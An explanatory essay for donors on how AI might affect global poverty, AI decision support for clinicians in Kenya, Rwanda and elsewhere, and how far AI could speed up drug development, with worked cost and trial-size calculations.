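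These percentages apply to very unequal incomes. If a low-income country gained 2.8%, half the US figure in the high scenario, a person there living on $2.50 a day would get an extra 7 cents a day, provided everyone's income in the country rose by the same percentage. The model can't show whether that would happen, because it leaves out inequality within countries. It also has no explicit unemployment, so it is poorly suited to test Korinek and Stiglitz's worry that workers will lose their export jobs.

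Much of the result depends on the share of jobs that AI could affect, which is about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people do manual work. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, likewise forecasts that poorer countries will gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. With fewer jobs exposed to AI, workers in these countries would gain less but also face less disruption. If AI learned to do physical work well, the possible gains and losses in poor countries would both be much larger than in these forecasts.

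The World Bank's growth scenarios are more optimistic, but they are not designed to show who gains. Without AI, productivity grows 0.8% a year from 2026 to 2039. AI adds 0.6 or 1 percentage point a year to that, or raises it to about 2.7% a year in a transformative case. The IMF's high scenario, by comparison, adds roughly 0.4 points a year to growth in world output. The World Bank applies the same boost to rich and poor countries, and notes that this is especially optimistic for the poor ones. The research estimates behind the scenarios also vary widely, from 0.07 to about 1 point a year for the United States, depending largely on how many tasks AI can improve and how quickly firms adopt it.

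The National (2026) reports that, according to the World Development Report, AI could raise the productivity of jobs by 16.2% in developing countries and 18.7% in advanced ones, which makes the gap look much smaller. These percentages are not a forecast of growth, because the World Development Report also projects a much lower effect on productivity in developing economies if exposure and adoption stay as they are.

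The timing of AI growth matters as well as its size. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, model economies that adopt AI at different times. In their model, advanced economies that are ready for AI grow faster straight away. Poorer ones adopt it later, and at first they grow more slowly because capital becomes more expensive. For example, a poorer country's government could pay more to borrow for a power station because investors elsewhere want to build data centres. The gap is temporary in the model but could last a long time. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also warned of a widening gap between countries in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025).

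How much AI helps the poorest depends heavily on factors outside the models themselves, such as electricity and internet access. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022. Those countries hold less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Many people there lack reliable electricity or a mobile phone, and AI models learn mostly from data in a few languages. A Hausa-speaking farmer without a smartphone may need a voice service in Hausa, which companies may have little reason to build. The World Bank points out that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies, and that middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This is encouraging for countries such as India and Brazil, but it is weak evidence that AI will spread as quickly in low-income countries such as Sudan.

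### What one point of growth could pay for

The forecasts differ mostly over how much AI will add to output. For the poorest, how much of that added output others share with them may matter more. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) makes it possible to compare the two.

The study uses household surveys from 34 countries where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live. If governments knew exactly how far each household fell below the older poverty line of $2.15 a day, they could close every gap for 0.08% of world output, or about $86 billion a year. In practice, they have to guess who is poor from signs such as what a house is made of. Some money goes to people who don't need it, and some households must get extra in case their need is underestimated. With transfers targeted this way, reducing the world's extreme poverty rate to 1% would cost $304 billion a year.

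The World Bank's count of 811 million uses the newer line of $3.00 a day. Moving to that line raised the cost by 64% in the 34 countries. If the same held worldwide, the bill would be:

$304 billion × 1.64 ≈ $500 billion a year

According to the study, the $304 billion is 0.47% of the output of OECD countries, which puts their total output at about $65 trillion. One extra percentage point of growth in a single year would add about $650 billion. Their economies would stay about 1% larger afterwards, so this extra income would come in every year and could pay for a yearly transfer.

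| Goal | Cost per year | Share of the income from one extra point of OECD growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fill every gap below $2.15 a day, with perfect information | $86 billion | 13% |
| Cut poverty at $2.15 a day to 1%, with workable transfers | $304 billion | 47% |
| Cut poverty at $3.00 a day to 1%, with workable transfers | about $500 billion | 77% |

If rich countries grew one percentage point faster for a single year, they could therefore almost end extreme poverty by giving away about three-quarters of the extra income. If AI made them grow one point faster every year for ten years, they would need to give only about 8% of the extra income.

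At current rates of giving, very little of the extra output would reach the poorest as aid. OECD donors gave $223 billion in aid in 2023, about 0.34% of their output. If they gave the same share of an extra $650 billion in output, aid would rise by $2.2 billion a year, less than half of 1% of what the transfers would cost. Producing $500 billion in new aid at that rate would require their economies to more than triple, and all the new aid would have to go to these transfers. A modest AI boom with generous sharing would therefore do far more for the poorest than an enormous boom with today's rate of aid, unless the boom also raised incomes directly in the countries where they live.

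### Would rich countries share the gains?

History gives little reason to expect sharing on this scale. Poverty fell greatly in China, India and elsewhere mainly because people earned more, and foreign aid played a much smaller part. In 2005 the UN Millennium Project estimated that meeting its development goals would take aid equal to 0.54% of rich countries' income by 2015. Donors were still giving well below that share in 2023, and aid has since fallen sharply. Rich countries could already afford to end extreme poverty without AI. The world spends 2.2% of its output on alcoholic drinks, about eight times what the transfers would cost at the $2.15 poverty line.

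Voters may be more willing than their governments to give foreign aid. The study reproduces a 2026 survey in which 73.5% of respondents in nine OECD countries supported giving 0.5% of national output to governments in poor countries, and 59.5% said they would give 0.5% of their own income if everyone in rich countries did so. But respondents didn't have to give any money or choose between foreign aid and a local hospital.

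Large transfers could also change the economies that receive them. In rural Kenya, village economies grew by about $2.50 for every dollar they received in cash, according to research that the study cites. But a large inflow of foreign money can raise the value of a country's currency and make its exports more expensive, which would hurt the factories that might otherwise employ poor people.

Most recent proposals to share AI profits would not send much money abroad. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to American citizens (Fortune, 2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Amodei has argued that billionaires should support higher taxes on AI wealth, or they will get a worse version "designed by a mob", according to Axios' *AI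 billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). OpenAI's foundation has committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption and to test ways of sharing the gains. A national tax or fund could pay for foreign aid, but voters who have just lost their jobs to AI would probably want the money spent on them first.

An older idea could include foreigners from the start. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. Such a promise costs little while huge profits are unlikely, so companies might agree to it early. But if those profits came, a company could save billions of dollars by escaping the promise, and it might also be powerful enough to do so.

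Philanthropy could help sooner. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, estimates in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) that the AI boom could produce $50 billion to $100 billion a year in giving over the next few years. Giving all of it to the poorest as cash would cover 10% to 20% of the $500 billion. CGD also warns that organisations delivering services in person can't grow quickly enough to use a sudden influx of money.

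Cash is easier to expand. *End of extreme poverty*, by Kharas, Michael Faye (GiveDirectly's chief executive) and colleagues, calls for targeted cash transfers, starting with an experiment across a whole country. Unlike smaller trials, this experiment could show what happens to prices, jobs and the currency when nearly every poor household gets money. A donor who holds the strong-evidence worldview could support it without believing any forecast about AI, and its results would be useful to whoever later has AI profits to share.

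## Judging AI in clinics that lack doctors

A family that receives cash can pay for a clinic visit, but the clinic may have no doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in OECD countries. In Kenya, patients mostly see clinical officers for everyday care. These officers train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In many villages the nearest help is a community health worker, who has much less training and deals with a set list of common problems such as malaria.

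These workers must decide what is wrong with a patient, whether to send them to hospital and what to prescribe. AI could answer their questions, check their decisions or read an X-ray that no specialist will see. Better decisions could save many lives. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

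### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Researchers have tested medical AI in four main ways. The ones that tell a donor most are also the hardest to carry out.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the AI knows the right answer | Local diseases, languages and shortages |
| Written cases | Whether experts approve of the AI's advice about a described patient | Whether the description is right and whether anyone follows the advice |
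| Errors in real visits | Whether clinicians who have the AI make fewer mistakes | Whether the mistakes would have harmed anyone |
| Patients' health | Whether fewer patients stay ill or die | Rare or slow effects, unless the trial is very large or long |

Language models do very well on the US medical licensing exam. But the exam questions supply the symptoms and test results that a health worker would have to gather, and they don't account for the right drug being out of stock.

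Tests that use written cases are closer to clinical work. Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) asked 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria to answer health questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic. But the participants weren't examining patients, so the study didn't test for problems such as missing a symptom or running out of time.

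In real visits, researchers usually look for errors in the clinician's notes. An AI that prompts people to write fuller notes will then seem to improve care even if patients get the same treatment. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter check at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Doctors examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then compared the workers' plans from before and after AI feedback without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes.

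### Answers to health workers' questions in Rwanda

Language models score differently on African medical exam questions than on American ones, so a high mark on an American exam is a poor guide to their usefulness in a Rwandan village. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers, who might use the AI, to record questions about typical patients. The workers came from four Rwandan districts and recorded the questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Local nurses rejected about a fifth of the questions as incomplete or unclear, leaving 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners (GPs) and senior nurses answered these, as did five language models.

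Experts rated the answers to 506 of these questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out anything important and whether it suited local conditions. The best two models, Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each averaged about 4.5. Gemini-2 outscored the GPs by 0.83 points on average, and even the weakest model outscored the local clinicians. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a GP's, although Rutunda and colleagues think the consulting fees they paid were higher than a GP's answer would normally cost.

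Length may explain part of the gap. The clinicians wrote briefly, and the GPs scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for not omitting important information. The raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers. In practice, a health worker who can ring the GP back may do well with a short reply.

The questions were also unusually good, because the researchers had trained the health workers to describe each case fully and the nurses threw out descriptions that lacked important details. A worker who overlooks a child's fast breathing will not mention it, and in this study the models had no chance to ask. The study is good evidence that language models can give sound advice about a well-described patient, but it can't show how often patients would get better care.

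### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinical officer's notes during the visit. A green light means the tool found no problem. Yellow means it has advice that the clinician can ignore, and red means the clinician must read a warning before continuing.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard an unusual sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

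*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The research team included employees of Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians graded the notes.

The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which makes it possible to work out how common such errors were without it:

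errors prevented per 100 visits = 100 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 7.2

errors per 100 visits without the tool = 7.2 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 55

By the graders' standard, more than half of the visits without AI involved a treatment error. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients seen without AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it, a difference that chance could explain. Most people who visit a clinic with a cold or an upset stomach recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so even a large fall in errors may do little for patients' health.

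Agweyu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial between April and July 2025. They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, symptoms had not cleared up. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

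On these raw numbers the tool did slightly worse. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If Kawangware's patients were sicker, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. WEMU reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could lead readers to think that fewer patients in the AI group stayed ill.

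The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit at Penda within two weeks is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is still possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or to how they handled high blood pressure and malnutrition. It cost 4 cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The tool may therefore pay for itself, depending on how much a clinic also spends on software and coaching.

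Clinics with lower standards than Penda's might benefit more from AI. Penda audits its clinicians' work and had already used a simpler reminder system without AI. Within a year of introducing that system, along with other improvements, it raised the rate at which clinicians followed guidelines from the national average of 40% to over 90%. A donor considering AI for a public clinic should therefore compare it with simple reminders as well as with no help. Clinicians in the trial's comparison group may also have learned from AI, since they worked alongside colleagues who had the tool and Penda had offered an earlier version since February 2024.

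### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

The case for AI is clearer when the task is narrow and a laboratory test can show whether the answer was right. About 30% of new tuberculosis cases go undiagnosed each year, according to *AI for Health. Landscape review to identify promising areas for impact*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors. A chest X-ray can detect the disease in people without symptoms. Many places have no radiologist to read the X-ray, so programs such as CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, give each one a score from 0 to 100. People whose X-rays score above a chosen threshold then have a laboratory test.

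Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. In a 2020 study of 5,565 X-rays from Pakistan, CAD4TB did about as well as expert radiologists, with a specificity of 76% when the researchers set its sensitivity to 90%.

Suppose a clinic uses the program at that setting to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis:

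cases flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.24 = 2,376

The clinic would find 90 of the 100 cases with 2,466 laboratory tests instead of 10,000. It could lower the threshold to miss fewer people, but it would then test more healthy ones. An independent 2021 comparison of 12 programs included an expert who caught 95.5% of cases but correctly cleared only 42.2% of people without the disease. CAD4TB correctly cleared a slightly larger share.

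Rethink Priorities calls CAD4TB one of the best-validated diagnostic tools it has seen, and in 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software as an alternative to human readers. But the validation studies measured accuracy, and a patient benefits only if the clinic follows up with a test and treatment. In Rethink Priorities' rough models, most of the value of such tools comes from screening more people. Where radiologists already read every X-ray, a program that only matches them finds few extra cases.

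A licence costs $10,000 to $13,000, or a little over $1 per person if a clinic screens 10,000 people. The X-ray machine and tests cost extra. A donor could do a lot of good by paying for screening where there is none. Paying to develop the software looks less useful, since Delft already supports itself without donations.

### How much frontier AI reaches poorer countries

CAD4TB relies on an older kind of AI, built for one task. Rethink Priorities listed 258 health organisations and rated 73 as highly likely to use "frontier AI", by which it means large language models and other general models that can handle text and images. It could confirm that 25 of those 73 work in low- and middle-income countries. Another 34 do not, and the rest were unclear. Among 72 organisations that use simpler methods, 39 work in poorer countries.

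These numbers are rough. The team searched only in English for about three and a half days, used chatbots for the first round of ratings, and often had little information beyond an organisation's website. They also counted organisations rather than patients. Still, the pattern makes commercial sense, because more than 200 of the 258 organisations are for-profit and hospitals in rich countries can pay more.

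Miller (2025) looked only at community health workers in poorer countries and found 38 programmes that use AI of any kind, 23 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Rethink Priorities describes a pilot in rural Ethiopia for health workers who lack smartphones and internet. They phone a government call centre, where trained staff put their questions to a language model that draws on national guidelines. Rethink Priorities found no published results from the pilot. It expects tools like this to need donors more than X-ray software does, because it is unclear whether anyone can make money from them.

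### From fewer errors to fewer deaths

A donor who wants to compare AI Consult with vaccines or bed nets needs an estimate of lives saved. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda, which implies about 400,000 visits in total (29,000 × 13.9). Estimating lives saved from these figures requires five more numbers, which neither Penda study measured. The percentages below are made up to show the method.

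| Assumption | Share | Visits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors prevented in a year (study estimate) | – | 29,000 |
| The patient's care improved, and not just the notes | 50% | 14,500 |
| The illness could have been fatal | 1% | 145 |
| The patient could get the right treatment | 80% | 116 |
| Nobody else would have corrected the error in time | 50% | 58 |
| The right treatment made the difference between life and death | 5% | 2.9 |

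On these assumptions, the tool would prevent about three deaths a year. Running the model would cost $16,000 (400,000 × $0.04), or about $5,500 per death prevented. If we also assume that Penda spends $150,000 a year on coaching, support and software, the cost would be about $57,000 per death prevented. The calculation also assumes that the fall in errors lasts all year.

The least certain number is probably the share of errors that involve a potentially fatal illness. The tool would prevent one death every three or four years if that share were 0.1%, and 29 a year if it were 10%.

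Six of the trial's roughly 9,700 patients died, which suggests about 250 deaths in 400,000 visits. Preventing three of those deaths would be a small effect, while preventing 29 would cut deaths by more than a tenth. The trial was far too small to rule out either. It also excluded emergencies, where a mistake is more likely to kill. I would not fund AI Consult as a way to save lives on this evidence, but a larger trial in public clinics with sicker patients could be well worth paying for.

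### Why good advice may not help patients

In Rwanda, four of the five models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower when they answered questions in Kinyarwanda instead of English, and they still beat the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers. But linguists had corrected the transcripts of the health workers' recordings before the models received them. A voice service would have to handle background noise and misheard words without that help.

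Elsewhere, developers have built for local languages from the start. WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. It handles messages in Swahili and Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English popular in Nairobi, and its developers have made versions in Twi and Hausa. It receives 15,000 questions a day and sends about 7% of messages straight to a nurse as potentially urgent, which limits the harm a bad automated answer could do.

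Shortages are harder to fix with better software, because AI can't interpret a malaria test that nobody could run. In a pilot in four Ugandan districts, AI interpreted fever cases that village health workers were also assessing. According to iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, the two usually agreed, but supplies sometimes ran out, devices worked poorly and connections failed.

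Even Penda's relatively well-equipped clinics often did not act on problems they had found. Among patients whom clinicians classed as at risk of diabetes, only 5.1% in the AI group and 5.8% in the comparison group had a test. Among adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% and 24%, respectively, started treatment. More accurate warnings would do little for these patients unless the clinics found out why so few were tested or treated.

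Clinicians also ignore advice they could follow. In the earlier Penda study, iAfrica reports, they initially ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had heeded the alerts. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully only 19.5% of the time and rejected it 23% of the time. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

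Penda could press its staff to follow more alerts, but they would then follow more of the bad ones too. As with the business adviser in Kenya, the tool is safest with users who can recognise bad advice, and long use might weaken that ability. Agweyu and colleagues raise this worry, citing a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that colonoscopy specialists lose skill after working with AI. That study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and performing a colonoscopy is quite different from treating a child with a fever.

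The evidence from Penda is more encouraging. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from it. They may have learned better medicine, or learned to fill in the fields that set off alerts when left blank, since unrecorded vital signs alone could trigger a red alert.

To test whether using the tool weakens clinicians' skills, a future trial could switch it off for everyone after a year and check whether those who had used it then make more errors than those who never had it. A loss of skill would matter most in clinics where the power or internet often fails, because clinicians there will regularly have to work without the tool.

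## Estimating how much sooner new treatments would arrive

Better medical advice helps only if a treatment exists. Patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, can take drugs that slow the damage but none that reverse it. The boldest hopes for AI in medicine are that it will find these missing treatments. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within the next decade or so. In the podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Dattani and Trefethen examine his prediction by going through each stage of making a drug. Both conclude that it won't happen that fast, though Trefethen thinks he is more hopeful than the average scientist.

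### The steps from an idea to a patient

Drug developers usually begin by choosing a target, a molecule in the body that a drug could act on to change the course of a disease. AI can search genetic data and published papers for targets that people have missed. Developers can also find a drug without understanding the disease. Tu Youyou searched more than 2,000 traditional recipes for a new malaria drug, tested the promising ones and isolated artemisinin from sweet wormwood. Trefethen thinks language models could help with searches like hers and help find new uses for existing drugs, many of which are cheap to make.

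The next task is to find a molecule that acts on the target. AI programs can predict a protein's shape and propose molecules to fit it, and they have made some of their clearest progress here. But databases already list more than a million molecules with known biological activity. Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, points out that binding to a target is only one requirement. A drug must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid affecting other parts of the body and be safe.

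Researchers then test the molecule in cells and animals. Animals often respond differently from people, which is one reason so many drugs fail later. Computer models of cells might eventually give better predictions, but they are at an early stage and researchers still need laboratory data to check them.

Trials in people come next. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dosage in a small group. Phase II trials test whether the drug shows signs of working in patients, and Phase III trials, which are usually much larger, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. AI can help choose the participants. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* describes a model that is three times as accurate as standard assessments at predicting whether people with early cognitive decline will develop Alzheimer's disease. This is useful because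 a drug that prevents decline can't show a benefit in people who wouldn't have declined without it.

Finally, a regulator reviews the results, and companies make and deliver the drug. AI can draft the paperwork but helps less with manufacturing. A second company can copy a simple chemical fairly easily once it knows the formula. But for a vaccine or another medicine that living cells produce, Trefethen suggests teaching a second factory the process can take 18 months and cost $10 million.

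### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That period would begin once such AI exists, which he thought in 2024 could be as early as 2026. By the end of it, he expects nearly all natural infectious diseases to be reliably preventable or treatable. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and people might live to 150.

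The AI he imagines would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing new methods and directing robots or people to carry out experiments. He argues that over half of biology's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

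These are good reasons to think scientists have missed important discoveries, but they don't show there are ten times as many to find. People remember the unlikely projects that worked, and nobody has a list of the equally clever ideas that failed.

Amodei accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that good data are scarce and that trials take time, so he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. His critics think these limits matter much more than he does. Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that AI does best on problems about single molecules, which are the furthest from the diseases most people get as they age. Much of the missing data on those diseases can only accumulate as people grow older. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, calls the claim about lifespan deluded.

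According to Asimov Press, the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s, a hundredfold rise over 60 years. Computers and laboratory equipment improved enormously in the same period, so better research tools don't guarantee cheaper medicines.

### Faster research, better drugs and slow trials

In an interview, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Two examples with made-up numbers show the difference.

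Example 1: faster research. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, of which 4 are research and 8 are trials and approval. AI makes the research ten times faster:

total time = 4 ÷ 10 + 8 = 8.4 years

The drug arrives 3.6 years sooner, which could save many lives. The argument that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths rests on gains like this. But even if the research took no time, patients would still wait 8 years for the drug.

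Example 2: better candidates. Suppose companies put 100 drugs into trials each year and 10% succeed, which is about the real success rate. AI doubles it:

new drugs per year = 100 × 0.20 = 20, instead of 10

Patients get twice as many new drugs, but each one takes as long as before.

Amodei's prediction is about the amount of progress, so a long wait for each drug does not refute it. But the length of trials determines how much of that progress reaches patients within his ten years. Suppose powerful AI arrives today and researchers start producing drug candidates at ten times the normal rate. With 0.4 years of research and 8 years of trials, the first of these drugs arrive after 8.4 years. Until then, patients get new drugs at the normal rate, from work that was already under way. For the last 1.6 years of the decade they get ten times as many:

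new drugs by year 10 = 8.4 + (1.6 × 10) ≈ 24 years' worth at the normal rate

| Time for trials and approval | First drugs from powerful AI | New drugs by year 10, in years' worth at the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | after 8.4 years | 24 |
| 4 years | after 4.4 years | 60 |
| 1 year | after 1.4 years | 87 |

On these assumptions, the prediction fails if trials take as long as they do now but comes true if they take half as long. It also requires ten times as many trials, with enough patients, doctors and money to run them. If hospitals could run only twice as many trials as now, the 24 years' worth in the first row would fall to about 12.

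### Whether trials can be much shorter

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it is worth taking. A more effective drug does need fewer patients. As a rule, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many. Amodei also cites the COVID vaccines, which by his count were approved in nine months, and thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

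COVID vaccines were unusually easy to test because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Teslo gives osteoporosis, which weakens bones, as a harder case. Tests in rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people, and 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

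The osteoporosis trials show that a drug can be likely to succeed and still be slow and expensive to test. They are weaker evidence about the drugs Amodei has in mind, because a much smaller trial would be enough to detect the effect of a drug that prevented nearly every fracture.

Safety sets a firmer limit. If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case:

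chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

The number is the same however well the drug works. A one-year trial also can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. Trefethen expects AI to help less with showing that a drug is safe than with showing that it works. He is more hopeful about treatments for people who are already very ill, since they may accept more risk than healthy people taking a preventive drug.

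Reforms that don't depend on powerful AI could also shorten trials. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint, such as bone density, instead of waiting to count fractures. AI could help find these signs, but according to Teslo, the obstacles in the 12-year effort to get bone density accepted were scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. She also recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

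A donor who wants treatments sooner may therefore do more good by paying for this kind of reform than for another drug-design program. But reform could go too far, since patients gain nothing from getting a drug sooner if it doesn't work. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will press the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for approval without a traditional trial of whether the drug works.

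### AI-designed drugs in 2026

Two drugs that people describe as AI-designed have reached the last stages of testing, but the description means something different for each.

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that one of the company's AI programs identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated and refined a molecule to block it. The trial's lead investigator says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

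Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on an earlier trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 ml. The difference of about 119 ml is promising. But the researchers split the 71 patients among several doses and the placebo, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that gets worse over years.

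The Phase III trial should give a much better answer. It aims to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, and the first patient took the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator estimates that approval will come three to four years after the start of Phase III if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Patients outside the trial will therefore probably wait until at least 2029, however quickly AI found the drug.

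Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to the market. Takeda, its Japanese owner, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* describes two Phase III trials with 1,801 patients in total. After 16 weeks, scalp psoriasis had cleared or almost cleared in 77% of patients on zasocitinib in one trial and 74% in the other, compared with 42% and 30% on an established drug, Otezla, and 7% and 13% on a placebo. In a separate trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, another psoriasis pill.

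These are strong results, but it is less clear how much AI contributed to them. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* says that zasocitinib was "designed with AI" without explaining what the AI did. AI presumably didn't find the target, because Sotyktu blocks the same enzyme. So zasocitinib suggests at most that AI can help improve on a known idea. If rentosertib succeeds, it would show that AI can help find a new one. We can't tell from either drug how many years AI saved, because nobody knows when chemists would have found the same molecules without it.

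Other results have been disappointing. Fortune (2025) reports that a drug from Recursion, another company that uses AI to develop drugs, was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working. Three drugs are far too few to show whether AI has raised the 10% success rate. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues for patience, because the early research on drugs now in trials is already finished. Even if this year's AI models are much better at designing drugs, most of the benefit would not reach patients until the 2030s.

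### Antibiotics and a disputed enzyme

AI has also found promising antibiotics. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that they had used a model to identify halicin, a compound that killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. (Someone could misuse similar methods to search for poisons.) Halicin is still not an approved medicine. The difficulty with antibiotics is commercial as well as scientific. Doctors hold new ones in reserve to stop bacteria becoming resistant, which, as Dattani and Trefethen explain, leaves companies with a small market and little reason to pay for trials.

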